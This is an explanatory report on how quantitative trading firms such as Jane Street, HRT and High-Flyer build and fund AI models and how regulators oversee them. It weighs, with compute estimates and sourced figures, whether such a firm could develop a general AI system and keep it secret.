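# Oversight of Advanced AI Built Inside Quantitative Trading Firms

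## What are quantitative trading firms, and who oversees them?

A quantitative trading firm uses mathematical models and software to buy and sell financial assets. Its researchers collect market data and look for patterns that tend to precede price changes. Its programmers then build systems that trade when a pattern recurs. The practice is decades old. Renaissance Technologies, an American firm, told staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2023 that it had traded with machine learning (software that improves at a task by finding patterns in data) for at least 30 years. More recently, some of these firms have begun to spend billions of dollars on computing power and to train their own AI models, which they do not sell.

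A single trade, with invented numbers, shows how the business works. Suppose a share trades at $50.00. The firm's computers take in recent prices and orders, and may also use less obvious data. The Senate staff's 2024 report on hedge funds mentions satellite images, weather predictions, social media sentiment and the movement of shipping containers. A model uses the data to predict that the share will trade at $50.03 in a minute. Another program compares the expected gain of three cents with the cost of trading, say one cent, checks that the purchase stays within the firm's risk limits, and sends an exchange an order for 10,000 shares. A minute later the firm sells. If the prediction was right, the firm has made two cents a share after costs, or $200. Many predictions are wrong, so the firm makes money only if its gains exceed its losses over a great many trades. A trading algorithm is software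 that decides on or places orders in this way, without a person approving each one.

Most of the work on a trading strategy comes before its first profitable trade. Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024), filed in a lawsuit against a competitor, describes one strategy's development in unusual detail, though it gives only one party's account. Jane Street began the research in 2018. In 2023 it risked its own capital on trades meant mainly to test whether a pattern was real, which many colleagues doubted. The results gave it signals for predicting market activity, and it used machine learning to refine the rules for acting on them. Over that time the team grew from five people to about twenty-five.

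### Proprietary firms, hedge funds and market makers

Jane Street calls itself a proprietary trading firm, meaning it trades its owners' money and has no outside fund investors to report to. In 2024 it employed more than 2,600 people and traded in 45 countries. Renaissance Technologies runs hedge funds, which are private funds that invest money from wealthy or institutional clients through an adviser. The Senate staff put the assets it managed at over $106 billion. Citadel Securities is a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a security and earns the difference between the two prices. It belongs to the same group as the hedge fund manager Citadel, but the two are separate businesses.

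Real firms do not fit neatly into these types. Jane Street trades its owners' money, but it also describes itself as one of the world's most successful liquidity providers, which is a market maker's work. The Bank of England's *Proprietary trading review* (2020), a study of banks, found proprietary trading and market making hard to tell apart, because in both a bank holds fast-changing positions on its own account and only the intent differs. Renaissance manages two funds for outsiders and a third, the Medallion Fund, only for its employees.

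Oversight depends most on who outside the firm is entitled to ask questions. A hedge fund's clients can ask, although the Senate staff found that funds told investors about AI only in general terms and left out how they reviewed their systems. A proprietary firm has no such clients, but it does have bankers. *Frenemies at the gates* (Jackson, 2026), a speech by a Bank of England executive director, describes the growing importance of "principal trading firms", specialist electronic market makers that trade on their own account. According to Central Banking's *Banks must keep up with high-speed traders*, rules made after the 2008 financial crisis pushed much market making out of banks and into such firms, which still depend on banks for credit and settlement. A bank that lends to a trading firm has good reason to study its positions and finances, but much less reason to study its research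 software.

### Why the firms keep secrets

A prediction loses its value once others trade on it. In the hypothetical trade above, suppose rivals find the same pattern and buy first. Their orders lift the price to $50.02 before the firm's order arrives. That leaves one cent of the expected gain, which the cost of trading uses up.

The economists McLean and Pontiff measured this effect in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, using portfolios based on 97 variables that published studies had shown to predict stock returns. Returns were 26% lower outside the period of the original study, a drop that may partly reflect chance patterns in the original data, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference of 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the strategies and traded on them. McLean told Fortune (2012), when the work was still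 a draft, that such trading brings prices closer to fundamental values and so makes the strategy less profitable. The same mechanism applies to a trading firm's private signals, but the percentages may not hold for them because they were measured on published strategies in shares.

Meng and Chen (2026) put it into a formula. In their model of investors who use AI, the excess return from a signal has a half-life

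h = ln 2 / (θ + δ),

where θ is the rate at which the signal would fade anyway and δ is the extra decay that comes from AI-driven investors trading on similar predictions. With θ at 0.10 a month and no such investors, the return halves in about seven months. If δ is also 0.10, it halves in three and a half. This is theory, and the numbers are only an illustration, but it explains why a firm would guard a model that its rivals could copy.

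A lawsuit by Jane Street shows how far trading firms go to guard their strategies. The firm accused two former traders and their new employer, the hedge fund manager Millennium, of taking a secret strategy, and blamed them for a 50% fall in its profits from that strategy in March 2024. The defendants denied the claims. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that one of the traders called the alleged loss of more than $150 million "not only wrong, but impossible" and said the pair had earned Millennium about $4 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024), defence lawyers also said that Jane Street's India options team had posted record results after the two left. The parties settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street-Millennium Trade Secrets Fight Ends in Settlement* (2024), so no court decided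 whether a rival's entry had caused the fall in profits.

The case is better evidence about secrecy than about decay. Jane Street redacted so much of its complaint that the public could not tell which market the strategy concerned. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the strategy's use of options in India and its $1 billion in earnings were disclosed by accident at a hearing. The complaint also alleges that one of the traders had proposed leaving the strategy's profits out of the firm's internal accounts because figures that large might attract attention.

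Firms use a few ordinary legal and practical tools to keep their methods secret. All Jane Street staff sign confidentiality agreements that outlast their employment, and the firm encrypts sensitive material and limits who may see it. Trade-secret law also protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A firm that published its methods would lose both this legal protection and the profits that depend on secrecy.

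Many firms also use non-compete clauses, which keep departing employees away from rivals while their knowledge goes out of date. Citadel lengthened its clause to 21 months for some portfolio managers, compared with about 12 at rival hedge funds, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Extends Non-Compete to 21 Months to Retain Talent* (2025). One recruiter told eFinancialCareers that 18 to 24 months had become standard for quantitative staff. Jane Street is the exception and does not usually ask for such clauses. The practice may change in Britain, where a government working paper of November 2025 raised the option of a complete ban, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Non-compete reform*. Meanwhile, many firms have been lengthening their clauses.

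### Who supervises them

Trading firms have several regulators, to whom they can disclose information that they keep secret from competitors. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers securities such as shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) covers derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on an underlying asset, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025). Brokerage firms also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for its members under SEC oversight, according to FINRA's *Financial Industry Investor Resources*. *Capital Markets and Securities Regulation* (Su, 2025) describes this kind of self-regulation as efficient and well informed, but says that someone has to make sure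 it does not favour the industry over the public.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises investment firms and supervises their conduct. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can take over the financial supervision of a large firm that deals on its own account. Under the PRA's *Designation of investment firms for prudential supervision by the Prudential Regulation Authority*, average gross assets above £15 billion are one sign that it should. In the European Union, national authorities license and supervise trading firms. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) writes common rules and works to make national supervision consistent. It directly supervises only a few kinds of business, and trading firms are not among those listed in ESMA (2025).

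| Body | Whom it supervises | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SEC (US) | Securities exchanges, broker-dealers, investment advisers, larger hedge funds | Investor protection; fair, orderly and efficient markets; capital formation |
| CFTC (US) | Futures exchanges, swap dealers, commodity pool operators and trading advisors | Integrity, resilience and vibrancy of derivatives markets |
| FINRA (US) | Member brokerage firms | Investor protection; market integrity |
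| FCA (UK) | Conduct of about 35,500 financial firms | Well-functioning markets; consumer protection, integrity, competition |
| Bank of England, through the PRA (UK) | About 1,500 banks, insurers and other institutions, including major investment firms | Safety and soundness of those firms |
| National authorities (EU), such as the Dutch AFM | Investment firms in their own country | Application of common EU rules |
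| ESMA (EU) | Credit rating agencies, some benchmark administrators and clearing houses, data reporting providers | Investor protection; orderly markets; financial stability |

One group can fall under many of these bodies at once. Jane Street's *Disclosures & Policies* lists two American subsidiaries that are SEC-registered broker-dealers and FINRA members, a British one under the FCA, a Dutch one under the AFM and another under Hong Kong's securities regulator. By contrast, Senate staff interviewed a start-up, AI Capital Management, that used AI models to trade less than $10 million of its own money. It had registered with neither the SEC nor the CFTC because it had no outside clients. Jurisdiction in American finance usually depends on a firm's legal form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025). Two firms may therefore do similar things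 under different rules, and how capable their software is does not affect who regulates them.

None of these bodies has AI safety in itself as a purpose. The PRA's objective mentions safety, but this means the financial safety of the firm. Part 1A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, *The Regulators*, lists the FCA's aims as consumer protection, integrity and competition. An FCA supervisor who wanted to know what a trading model could do besides trade would have to connect the question to one of these aims.

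Regulators pay attention to AI as something that affects markets. In April 2026 the Bank of England warned about its use in trading and credit assessment, which shape market behaviour and financial stability (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates*). American agencies describe their approach as "technology-neutral". Regulators told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, that existing law generally applies whether or not a firm uses AI, and most thought their powers sufficient for now (GAO, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*, as described in JD Supra's *GAO report focuses on AI use in financial services*). This position is defensible for supervising trading, since a manipulative order does the same harm whatever produced it, but it also means that a supervisor may never need to ask how capable a model is.

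### How an AI laboratory differs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to their models, so customers and independent researchers can try them. With a major release, the companies also usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, on the tests they ran and the risks they found. A trading firm that uses its model only internally has no customers for it and no release to document. The difference is one of degree, because AI laboratories also run unreleased models, and outsiders know less about those.

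A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, so a model trained only to forecast the price of one share would not qualify. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. Some laws use a figure of this kind to define a frontier model. Internal deployment means using an AI system inside the organisation that built it, without releasing it to customers or the public.

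An autonomous system pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions with little human approval. An ordinary trading algorithm also acts without approval, but it can only place, change or cancel orders. An autonomous system might write software, run experiments or send messages to reach its goal.

The firms do not use this vocabulary consistently. Citadel told the Senate staff that it does not use the term "AI trading", Renaissance preferred to speak of machine learning, and Bridgewater, another large hedge fund manager, called its investment systems "expert systems". All six firms in the inquiry said that people review their systems and trades, but none could name a fixed point at which a person must step in. An outsider who asked such a firm whether it had built an autonomous system might therefore get an honest "no" and learn very little from it.

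Could a highly capable autonomous system arise inside a quantitative trading firm, and if one did, would anyone outside the firm know?

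## How much AI do trading firms build?

Jane Street and XTX Markets, a British trading firm, each report having tens of thousands of the chips used to train AI. They and their rivals use these chips mainly to predict prices. Nobody outside the firms checks the figures, many of which come from job advertisements, suppliers' press releases or unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. According to *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026), the firms have become more open largely because they compete with AI laboratories for the same recruits. This competition also gives them a reason to make their computing power sound impressive.

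### Jane Street's chips and contracts

Most AI developers train their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center* gives the most exact count of a trading firm's GPUs, describing a Texas site with 4,032 liquid-cooled GPUs in 56 racks.

Jane Street has many more GPUs elsewhere. eFinancialCareers' *Jane Street's AI jobs have more going for them than $300k salaries* quotes a job advertisement that mentions "tens of thousands" of high-end GPUs. A year earlier, the same outlet had guessed 5,000. In May 2026, Ron Minsky, who co-leads the firm's technology group, also spoke of tens of thousands and expected hundreds of thousands soon, according to 杨's *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*, a Chinese-language article relaying Bloomberg's reporting.

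Jane Street also rents computing power. In April 2026 it committed about $6 billion to the cloud company CoreWeave, according to a CoreWeave press release (2026). A second contract, with the data-centre company Crusoe, is reportedly worth about $13 billion over five years. The Next Web's *Jane Street signs $13bn five-year AI cloud deal with Crusoe* takes that figure from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and neither company has confirmed it. The $19 billion often quoted for the two contracts includes this unconfirmed figure.

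Jane Street also bought $1 billion of CoreWeave shares in April and another $3 billion in December, according to Hedgeweek's *Jane Street invests further $3bn in AI cloud provider CoreWeave*. These purchases help finance a supplier and are separate from the $19 billion.

Finally, the firm wants another data centre of its own, with 100 to 200 megawatts of capacity, to train internal models for tasks such as predicting asset prices. The talks 杨 describes were at an early stage, and the firm had not chosen a site. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, estimates that 200 megawatts can run about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At that ratio, the new data centre could run about 55,000 to 110,000 of them.

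### The other firms

McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* collects the figures that other firms give on their websites and in job listings, along with the firms' known cloud suppliers.

| Firm | Chips | Cloud suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| XTX Markets | Over 25,000 GPUs, up from 20,000 in 2024 | None listed |
| Hudson River Trading (HRT) | No count; clusters "larger than most national labs" | CoreWeave, Lambda, Google, Amazon |
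| Citadel Securities | No count | Google |
| Jump Trading | "Thousands" of GPUs and Google chips | None listed |
| Susquehanna | "Thousands" of GPUs | None listed |
| Quadrature | 2,000 GPUs | None listed |

XTX is also building five data centres in Finland at a cost of $1 billion, according to eFinancialCareers.

HRT, an American market maker, signed a larger agreement with CoreWeave in August 2026. HRT will use two recent types of Nvidia system to train models, according to the press release in StorageNewsletter's *Hudson River Trading to Build Next-Gen Research Platform* (2026). The companies did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg reported that it is in the billions of dollars, according to Channel Insider's *Hudson River Trading Expands CoreWeave Partnership in Multibillion-Dollar AI Deal* (2026).

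A Bloomberg feature of 22 October 2026, which McMurray summarises, reports that HRT has built a data centre in caverns inside a Norwegian mountain, where water from a nearby fjord cools the machines. It also reports that Citadel Securities has greatly increased its use of Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units. The firm told Bloomberg that these are four times more powerful than GPUs and 30% cheaper. An outsider cannot work out the firm's total computing power without knowing both which GPU it meant and how many Google chips it rents.

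### Jane Street's spending compared with an AI laboratory's

Jane Street can easily afford its contracts. It took in $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, 11% more than its nearest rival, JPMorgan, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* reports that the firm made $16.1 billion in revenue and $10.3 billion in profit in the first quarter of 2026. Spread evenly over five years, the Crusoe contract would cost $2.6 billion a year, or about 7% of Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue. However, Bloomberg attributes part of the profit to the rising value of the firm's stakes in private companies, and Jane Street can't spend those gains on chips until it sells the stakes or borrows against them.

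OpenAI lost $6.95 billion in the same quarter, Blockworks reports. A company losing that much needs outside money to keep buying computing power, and its investors and lenders will ask what the money is for, whereas Jane Street can pay out of profits.

The largest AI developers still buy more computing power than Jane Street. The Next Web's *Jane Street commits $6 billion to CoreWeave* (2026) puts CoreWeave's contracts with Meta at $35 billion and with OpenAI at $12 billion. The OpenAI figure understates the company's computing power because it covers only one supplier. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis counted about 200 megawatts of cooling capacity at Colossus 2, a site that the AI company xAI had begun less than six months earlier. The data centre that Jane Street is planning would at most match Colossus 2 at that early stage. Even so, Jane Street may well outspend many smaller AI companies.

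### How large a model could the chips train?

The number of operations that a group of chips can perform is

C = N × r × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, r is the operations each can do per second, u is the share of that speed they reach in practice, and t is the time in seconds.

Jane Street does not name the chip in its Texas data centre. But 4,032 GPUs in 56 racks makes 72 per rack, which is the number in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*, a listener's notes on an interview with Minsky, also mentions Nvidia's GB200 systems, which come in such racks. The GB200 is therefore a reasonable guess. Each of its GPUs can do about 2.5×10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose they reach 40% of that speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the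 Texas site could perform

4,032 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 3×10^25 operations.

If Jane Street has 50,000 such chips in all, they could perform about 4×10^26 operations in the same time, above the 10^26 that some laws use to define a frontier model. This second result is much less certain, because "tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 or 90,000, and some of the chips are probably older. If all 50,000 chips performed only 10^15 operations a second, the total would fall to about 1.6×10^26.

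These sums show that Jane Street has the capacity to train a model of that size, but they are no evidence that it has done so. The firm's statements about its work suggest that it divides its chips among many smaller jobs. Minsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as quoted by Blockworks, that much of the value comes from researchers "trying lots of very different new things". According to *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*, the firm uses spare chips to retrain old models and run simulations. No single site can draw enough electricity for all its chips, so the firm spreads them over several sites, which makes one very large training run harder. In Optiver's *Accelerated computing in trading, powered by NVIDIA*, Ioana Boier of Nvidia describes a similar pattern across the industry, with much of the computing going into research and comparatively little into live trading.

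### What the price models do

An exchange keeps a limit order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Every new order, cancellation and trade changes the list, and a busy market produces an enormous number of these events.

Iain Dunning, HRT's head of AI research, described how the firm uses this stream in the Odd Lots podcast episode *How Hudson River Trading Actually Uses AI*. According to Spoken Goods' summary of the episode (2025), raw orders and trades are by far the most useful input for predicting prices minutes or hours ahead. News and company filings matter more over several days. HRT's models process market events in sequence, much as a language model processes pieces of words, and the two kinds of training have become very similar.

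The usual target is a fair value, meaning an estimate of what an asset is really worth. In its simplest form this is the expected price a short time ahead:

V = E[P(t+h) | x(t)],

where P(t+h) is the price after an interval h and x(t) is all the data the model has received by time t. As in the earlier example of the $50 share, other software then decides whether to trade. At HRT, no neural network sends orders to an exchange directly. Separate programs, which people have audited, check each plan for risk and carry it out.

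The predictions are slightly better than chance. Spoken Goods gives 50.1% as an example of how often a model might be right. Suppose each correct prediction gains one dollar, each wrong one loses a dollar, the results are independent and trading costs nothing. After n trades, the expected profit is 0.002n dollars, while luck typically moves the result by about √n dollars in either direction. It takes a million trades for the expected profit to reach twice the size of that random swing. Finding a pattern this faint is as hard as exploiting it, which is why the firms need so much data.

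It also leads to models that differ from those of the AI laboratories. A laboratory typically trains one general model to handle every task. According to *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*, Jane Street builds many specialised models, which tend to be smaller but learn from vast amounts of noisy data. A CoreWeave sales executive said that Jane Street "operates like a frontier lab", which may be a fair description of its computing needs.

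### Speed against predictive power

A larger model can usually predict better, but it takes longer. In an interview quoted by Blockworks, Marc Khoury of HRT said that large language models predict well one minute ahead but are "not fast enough to monetize it". If a model takes 50 seconds to forecast the next minute, the firm has ten seconds left to trade on the forecast, and faster rivals may already have moved the price. Khoury says that much of his job is finding the "Pareto frontier", the set of models that can't become more accurate without becoming slower.

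Some of Jane Street's strategies must respond within 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). For these, the firm uses very simple models built into programmable chips that connect directly to the network cable. It can run more complex models when it has a few milliseconds, and large models in a distant data centre when a decision can wait hours.

*The Inference-Compute Frontier for Limit Order Book Prediction* (Hedges, 2026) measured the trade-off between accuracy and computation on a public order-book dataset. Hedges fitted a curve to the accuracy of small and medium models, then used it to predict the accuracy of models that needed between 56 and 2,515 times as much computation. The curve explained 93% of the variation in accuracy among the best models at each level of computation. The link with running time was weaker, because some designs make better use of the hardware.

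Better design and richer data can partly substitute for model size. *Event History Over Scale* (2026) describes a 39-kilobyte model that made a prediction in under a millisecond on an ordinary Apple processor. It needed 113 times fewer operations than one competing model but ran only about five times as fast. Models of the same size also predicted better when given data on individual orders. A millisecond is still 10,000 times longer than 100 nanoseconds, so the fastest strategies need something even simpler.

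Large models make more sense for slower trades. HRT increasingly holds positions for days or even weeks, according to Bloomberg's *More Risk, Less Speed* (2025). For these trades it can use a model that takes minutes to run, and news and filings become worth reading.

### Do market models improve with scale?

Researchers outside the large trading firms have begun to publish foundation models for market data. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M3*, trained models with up to 1.27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on about 31.9 billion order events from 800 Chinese shares. They measured loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the event that actually comes next. A fall of 0.1 means that this probability rises by about 10% on average. Their results fit the formula

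L = 5.37 + 1.60/M^0.38 + 1.00/D^0.31,

where M is the model's size in millions of parameters and D is the training data in billions of tokens, with one token for each order event.

For the largest model and the full data, the formula gives a loss of about 5.82. A model ten times larger would lower it by about 0.06, and ten times more data would lower it by about 0.17. No increase in model size or data would bring the loss below 5.37, which is 92% of the 5.82. Small reductions could still be valuable, because a trading firm can profit from a very small edge.

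Zhang and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to models of up to 366 million parameters and then predicting the loss of the largest model. The prediction was within 0.53% of the actual loss, or about 0.03. That error is large relative to the improvement from the larger size, which reduced the loss by only about 0.06.

*Fine-Tuning an Order-Flow Foundation Model for Sub-Second Forecasting* (2026), which used Bitcoin orders, also found that data mattered more than model size. Increasing the model's size from 300 million to 460 million parameters lowered the loss by only 0.015. Using data that ended 15 days closer to the test period lowered it by about 0.5, and using 3.9 times as much data lowered it by about 0.16. The benefit of newer data fits Jane Street's practice of constantly retraining its models. However, when the researchers adapted the models to forecast price direction 0.2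 seconds ahead, more data helped more than newer data. A model that is better at predicting the next order is therefore not always better at predicting the price. The researchers compared only one pair of models for each effect.

The variety of training data matters too. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026) trained models on simulated markets. A model trained on only one type of market failed on new types, with a loss of 3.57 when the best possible was 1.34. Models came close to the best possible loss only when trained on about 256 types.

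All these models are tiny compared with what the trading firms could train. *TradeFM* (2026), another model of this kind, has 524 million parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, the largest M3 model took about 2.4×10^20 operations to train if it saw all its data once. Jane Street's Texas chips could do that in about a minute. The published work shows that scale helps somewhat, but not what would happen with 100,000 times more computation.

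### Language models and agents

Price models are only one kind of AI that these firms use. Some firms may also train or adapt language models, although the public evidence is thin. McMurray writes that trading firms train their own language models to find useful signals in messy data, but gives no sizes or examples. Blockworks uses "LLM" (large language model) even for models that predict prices, so it is hard to tell which kind the firms have built. Jane Street recruits people who have trained language models from scratch, according to *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*. The clearest link between a trading firm and general language models is DeepSeek, which develops such models and grew out of a Chinese hedge fund.

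General language models have not been a ready substitute for a trader. In *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*, the Dutch trading firm Optiver reports testing several in a simulation designed for its own staff. The models often adjusted their prices correctly after new information and made a sensible trade, but then failed to adjust again when more information arrived. Models released about six months later did better but still fell short of Optiver's traders, though newer ones may now match them.

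Firms also use agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, for programming and research. They often build these on models from AI laboratories, which charge by the token. Odd Lots' *Inside Hudson River Trading's Blistering Token Burn* discusses HRT's spending on tokens. At Citadel Securities, agents read project reports, messages and code changes to find projects that may run into trouble. Robinson describes a test on past records in which 18% of the apparently healthy projects that the system flagged got into difficulty within three months, compared with 10% of those it did not flag.

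An agent that can write software is much closer to an autonomous system than a price model is, and it can help build price models. At Man Group, a British hedge fund manager, a system of research agents has produced 15 to 20 trading models that people then approved, according to The Transcript Desk's *One of the World’s Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*. The company's token use has grown 86-fold since January, though its executives could not yet put a monetary value on the increase.

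## Could a trading firm produce a general AI system and keep it secret?

One quantitative hedge fund has already produced a major AI developer. High-Flyer, based in Hangzhou, China, built a portfolio of 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by using AI models to choose its investments. Reuters reporter Baptista traced the firm's chip purchases through its website and WeChat posts. In 2020 High-Flyer switched on a cluster of 1,100 Nvidia A100 GPUs that had cost 200 million yuan. A year later it finished a second cluster of about 10,000 A100s, which cost 1 billion yuan.

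In 2023 High-Flyer announced on WeChat that it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. It promised to create an independent research group for this purpose, which became DeepSeek. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also leads DeepSeek. He owns 55% of High-Flyer but holds 99% of the voting rights, so he could direct the firm towards AGI without anyone else's vote.

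DeepSeek-V3, the language model that made the company famous, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost $5.576 million. That widely quoted figure excludes earlier research and experiments. High-Flyer's two A100 clusters alone had cost more than $160 million.

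Trading firms now own enough chips to repeat this training run easily. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters in use, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took

6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 ≈ 3.3×10^24 operations,

or about a thirtieth of 10^26. At 40% of full speed, High-Flyer's second cluster could have done that much arithmetic in about a month. Jane Street's Texas site could do it in under ten days, if its GPUs are GB200s.

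### DeepSeek today

DeepSeek's models are now very widely used, though they are not the most capable. In the last full week of November 2026, one of them processed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models. That was nearly 40% of the platform's traffic, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*. The best Chinese model, from another company, ranked only 11th on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's capability ranking, according to the same article.

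DeepSeek has also stopped relying on High-Flyer's money. In 2024 Liang said that the American embargo on advanced chips was his problem and that money never had been. In June 2026 the company closed its first outside funding round, worth more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). A second round valued it at about $91.7 billion, and the investors included Tencent and China Mobile (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*). Liang kept control and told investors that he still wanted to build AGI (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The change suggests that High-Flyer's profits were enough to start an AI laboratory but not to keep it near the frontier. Jane Street makes far more money and might be able to fund a laboratory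 for longer.

DeepSeek is a precedent for a trading firm building a general AI model, but not for keeping one secret. High-Flyer announced the project, and DeepSeek published V3's weights (the trained values of its parameters) for anyone to download. Governments can respond to DeepSeek because it is so visible. In October 2026, for example, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted the company and its models in federal civilian procurement, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026).

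Even so, a firm can disclose a great deal without many people noticing. High-Flyer had described its clusters on its website years earlier, but DeepSeek still took most outsiders by surprise, and the release of its models set off a worldwide sell-off of technology shares in early 2025.

### Other Chinese funds

At least two other Chinese quantitative funds have links to general AI projects. Ubiquant, a leading fund manager, raised 2.6 billion yuan for a new fund within hours, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Quantum Funds Surge in Popularity as AI Outperforms Human Traders* (2026). IQuest, a research group linked to Ubiquant, has released AI models for programming. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

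IQuest's later model works as an agent. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports that it scores 64.6 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 73.7 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies have since released stronger models. A group with roots in trading can therefore, with a lag of some months, get fairly close to the large laboratories on at least one useful skill.

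Feng Ji, founder of the hedge fund manager Baiont Quant, announced an AGI company called Cosmic Dawn in July 2026. In a statement relayed by TMTPost's *百亿级量化私募设立AGI公司*, he said he had tried to hire only AI specialists at Baiont and to treat investing as purely an AI problem. Cosmic Dawn plans to build an operating system for agents, then organise thousands of them to work towards a single goal. Unlike DeepSeek and OpenAI, it will not train a base model from scratch, according to CFi.CN's *中国量化大佬转身押注AGI，复刻DeepSeek创业路径* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

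All three projects are public, but this is weak evidence that such projects usually become public, because a fund that built a general system and kept it secret would not appear on the list.

### The argument for a secret system

The argument that a trading firm might build a general AI system in secret rests on three premises:

- The firm has enough money, chips and talent.
- Trading rewards general intelligence, so the firm has a reason to build it.
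- A secret system earns more than one whose maker sells access to it.

A few firms, including Jane Street, do have the resources. According to *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*, the firm finds it easier to buy more chips than to recruit exceptional people and find enough experienced staff to mentor them. Its huge stores of market data would be little help in training a general model, which needs text and code. High-Flyer also had to move from market data to text and code, and it succeeded.

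A trading firm may have enough resources to train a large model but not enough to match the leading laboratories. In *Dwarkesh in the Datacenter* (2026), an economist on the blog Marginal Revolution recalled that he had once expected consciousness to appear first in financial AI systems, because they ran on the most computing power. The largest AI developers now buy much more computing power than any known trading firm and concentrate it on general models. A trading firm could narrow the gap with better methods, as DeepSeek did, but the laboratories are looking for them too.

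### Is trading "AGI complete"?

Ron Minsky of Jane Street calls trading "AGI complete", adapting the computer science term "NP-complete". An efficient solution to any NP-complete problem would also solve a whole class of other problems. His reason, quoted by Blockworks, is that "all of the different problems of the world" end up influencing trading. An election or a failed harvest can move a price, so a perfect forecaster would have to understand politics and farming.

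But a trading firm can profit from a model that is right only 50.1% of the time, and such a model may contain no knowledge of elections. Training rewards whatever reduces the forecasting error, and recent orders are usually the most useful guide to the next minute.

General knowledge matters more for forecasts over weeks or months, but there are far fewer price changes to learn from over those periods. An American share trades for 390 minutes a day on about 252 days a year, which gives about 98,000 one-minute price changes a year but only 12 monthly ones. Even 5,000 shares give only 60,000 monthly changes a year, and many of these are not independent, because shares tend to rise and fall together. On the Jane Street podcast Signals and Threads, the researcher In Young Cho discusses this combination of little data and a lot of noise. Jane Street's *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning*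 adds that market patterns change after events such as pandemics and that the firm's own trades alter the data it is trying to model.

A model trained only on prices and orders will therefore probably become a narrow expert. A model can learn much more about the world from text, so a firm that wants a system with that broader understanding would do better to train or adapt a language model. Minsky's claim is better as a description of how hard trading could become than as a prediction of what his firm's models will learn.

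Trading firms still have an incentive to build something more general, and that incentive may be growing. HRT, for example, now holds some positions for weeks. At Jane Street, people still take charge when markets become extremely volatile, and they judge whether the other side of a large trade knows something they do not. Volatile days are also the most profitable for firms like Jane Street. A system that could make these judgments would be valuable to the firm, and it would have to be much more general than a price model.

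### Would secrecy pay more than sales?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, argued in a March 2026 social media post that financial markets would be the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI. He wrote that the first laboratory to build one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), an AI-generated article from gentic.news, quotes the post, and Nikulina's *Financial markets offer fastest profits for superhuman AI, Ethan Mollick notes* describes it similarly. Mollick was writing about AI laboratories, but a trading firm would have even more reason to keep such a system secret because it already has the accounts, data and exchange connections.

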